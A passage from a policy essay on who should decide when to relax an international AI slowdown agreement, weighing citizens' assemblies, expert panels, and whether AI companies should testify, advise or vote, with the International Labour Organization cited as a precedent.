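The assembly's membership would also make Washington unlikely to trust it with the decision. An assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would have about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans, while Washington has half the votes on MIRI's council. Washington would also doubt whether the Chinese members could contradict Beijing in public and go home safely. An assembly that one side doubts can't be the witness that Landemore and Tang have in mind.

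Members of a citizens' assembly don't need the expertise to judge an alignment method. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secret information. In an AI agreement, the assembly could set the acceptable risk, such as the 2% in the five-state model, and a panel of researchers would estimate whether an increase stayed below it. Choosing the figure would be a value judgement, which a few hundred people who had studied the question could make at least as well as a few hundred diplomats.

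The assembly could also choose between complete sets of relaxation terms. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes something similar for the principles that guide AI models. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about AI, then select three sets of principles from drafts by companies, researchers and members of the public. Choosing between drafts would spare members from writing technical rules, but it would give great influence to whoever wrote the drafts and the briefing materials. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the briefings, but an international assembly would need critics of the industry to help write them.

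### Should AI companies testify, advise or vote?

AI companies know how capable their unreleased models are, what went wrong during training, and how much computation a given capability now requires. Without that last figure, nobody can say which capabilities a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow.

Most AI companies have a great deal to gain from a higher limit, though a leading company might prefer strict conditions that its smaller competitors couldn't afford to meet. After a private meeting with senior developers, Wagman believed their safety concerns were genuine, but still thinks it was fair to ask whether calls to slow down also served competitive interests. MIRI notes that companies outside the agreement could make huge profits from superintelligence but wouldn't be liable for the damage if it killed everyone. A company voting on whether to relax the agreement would have the same incentive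 to take that risk.

The International Labour Organization offers a precedent for giving business a vote. At its annual conference, each country has two delegates for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and all four vote separately. Employers who have helped to write a standard may be more willing to follow it. But the workers' delegates are there to oppose them, and the AI industry faces no comparable organised group. Giving each leading AI company a vote would also look to China like giving the United States extra votes, since several of those companies are American.

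Advice from companies is easier to accept, because a panel can ignore it. Companies could explain whether a proposed test is practical and how a developer might cheat on it, and the panel could publish what they said. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that civil society should write the rules instead of the industry or the universities it increasingly funds. Excluding them from drafting the relaxation conditions makes more sense than barring a safety panel from consulting them, because many of the experts have ties to the industry, as with methyl bromide.

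Testimony should be compulsory. The treaty could require companies to hand over their safety results, including failed tests, and penalise them for hiding any. The panel should also hear from employees. According to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown, so a company's official position may differ from what its engineers think. Employees who testify would need legal protection, and the panel should question them without their managers in the room.
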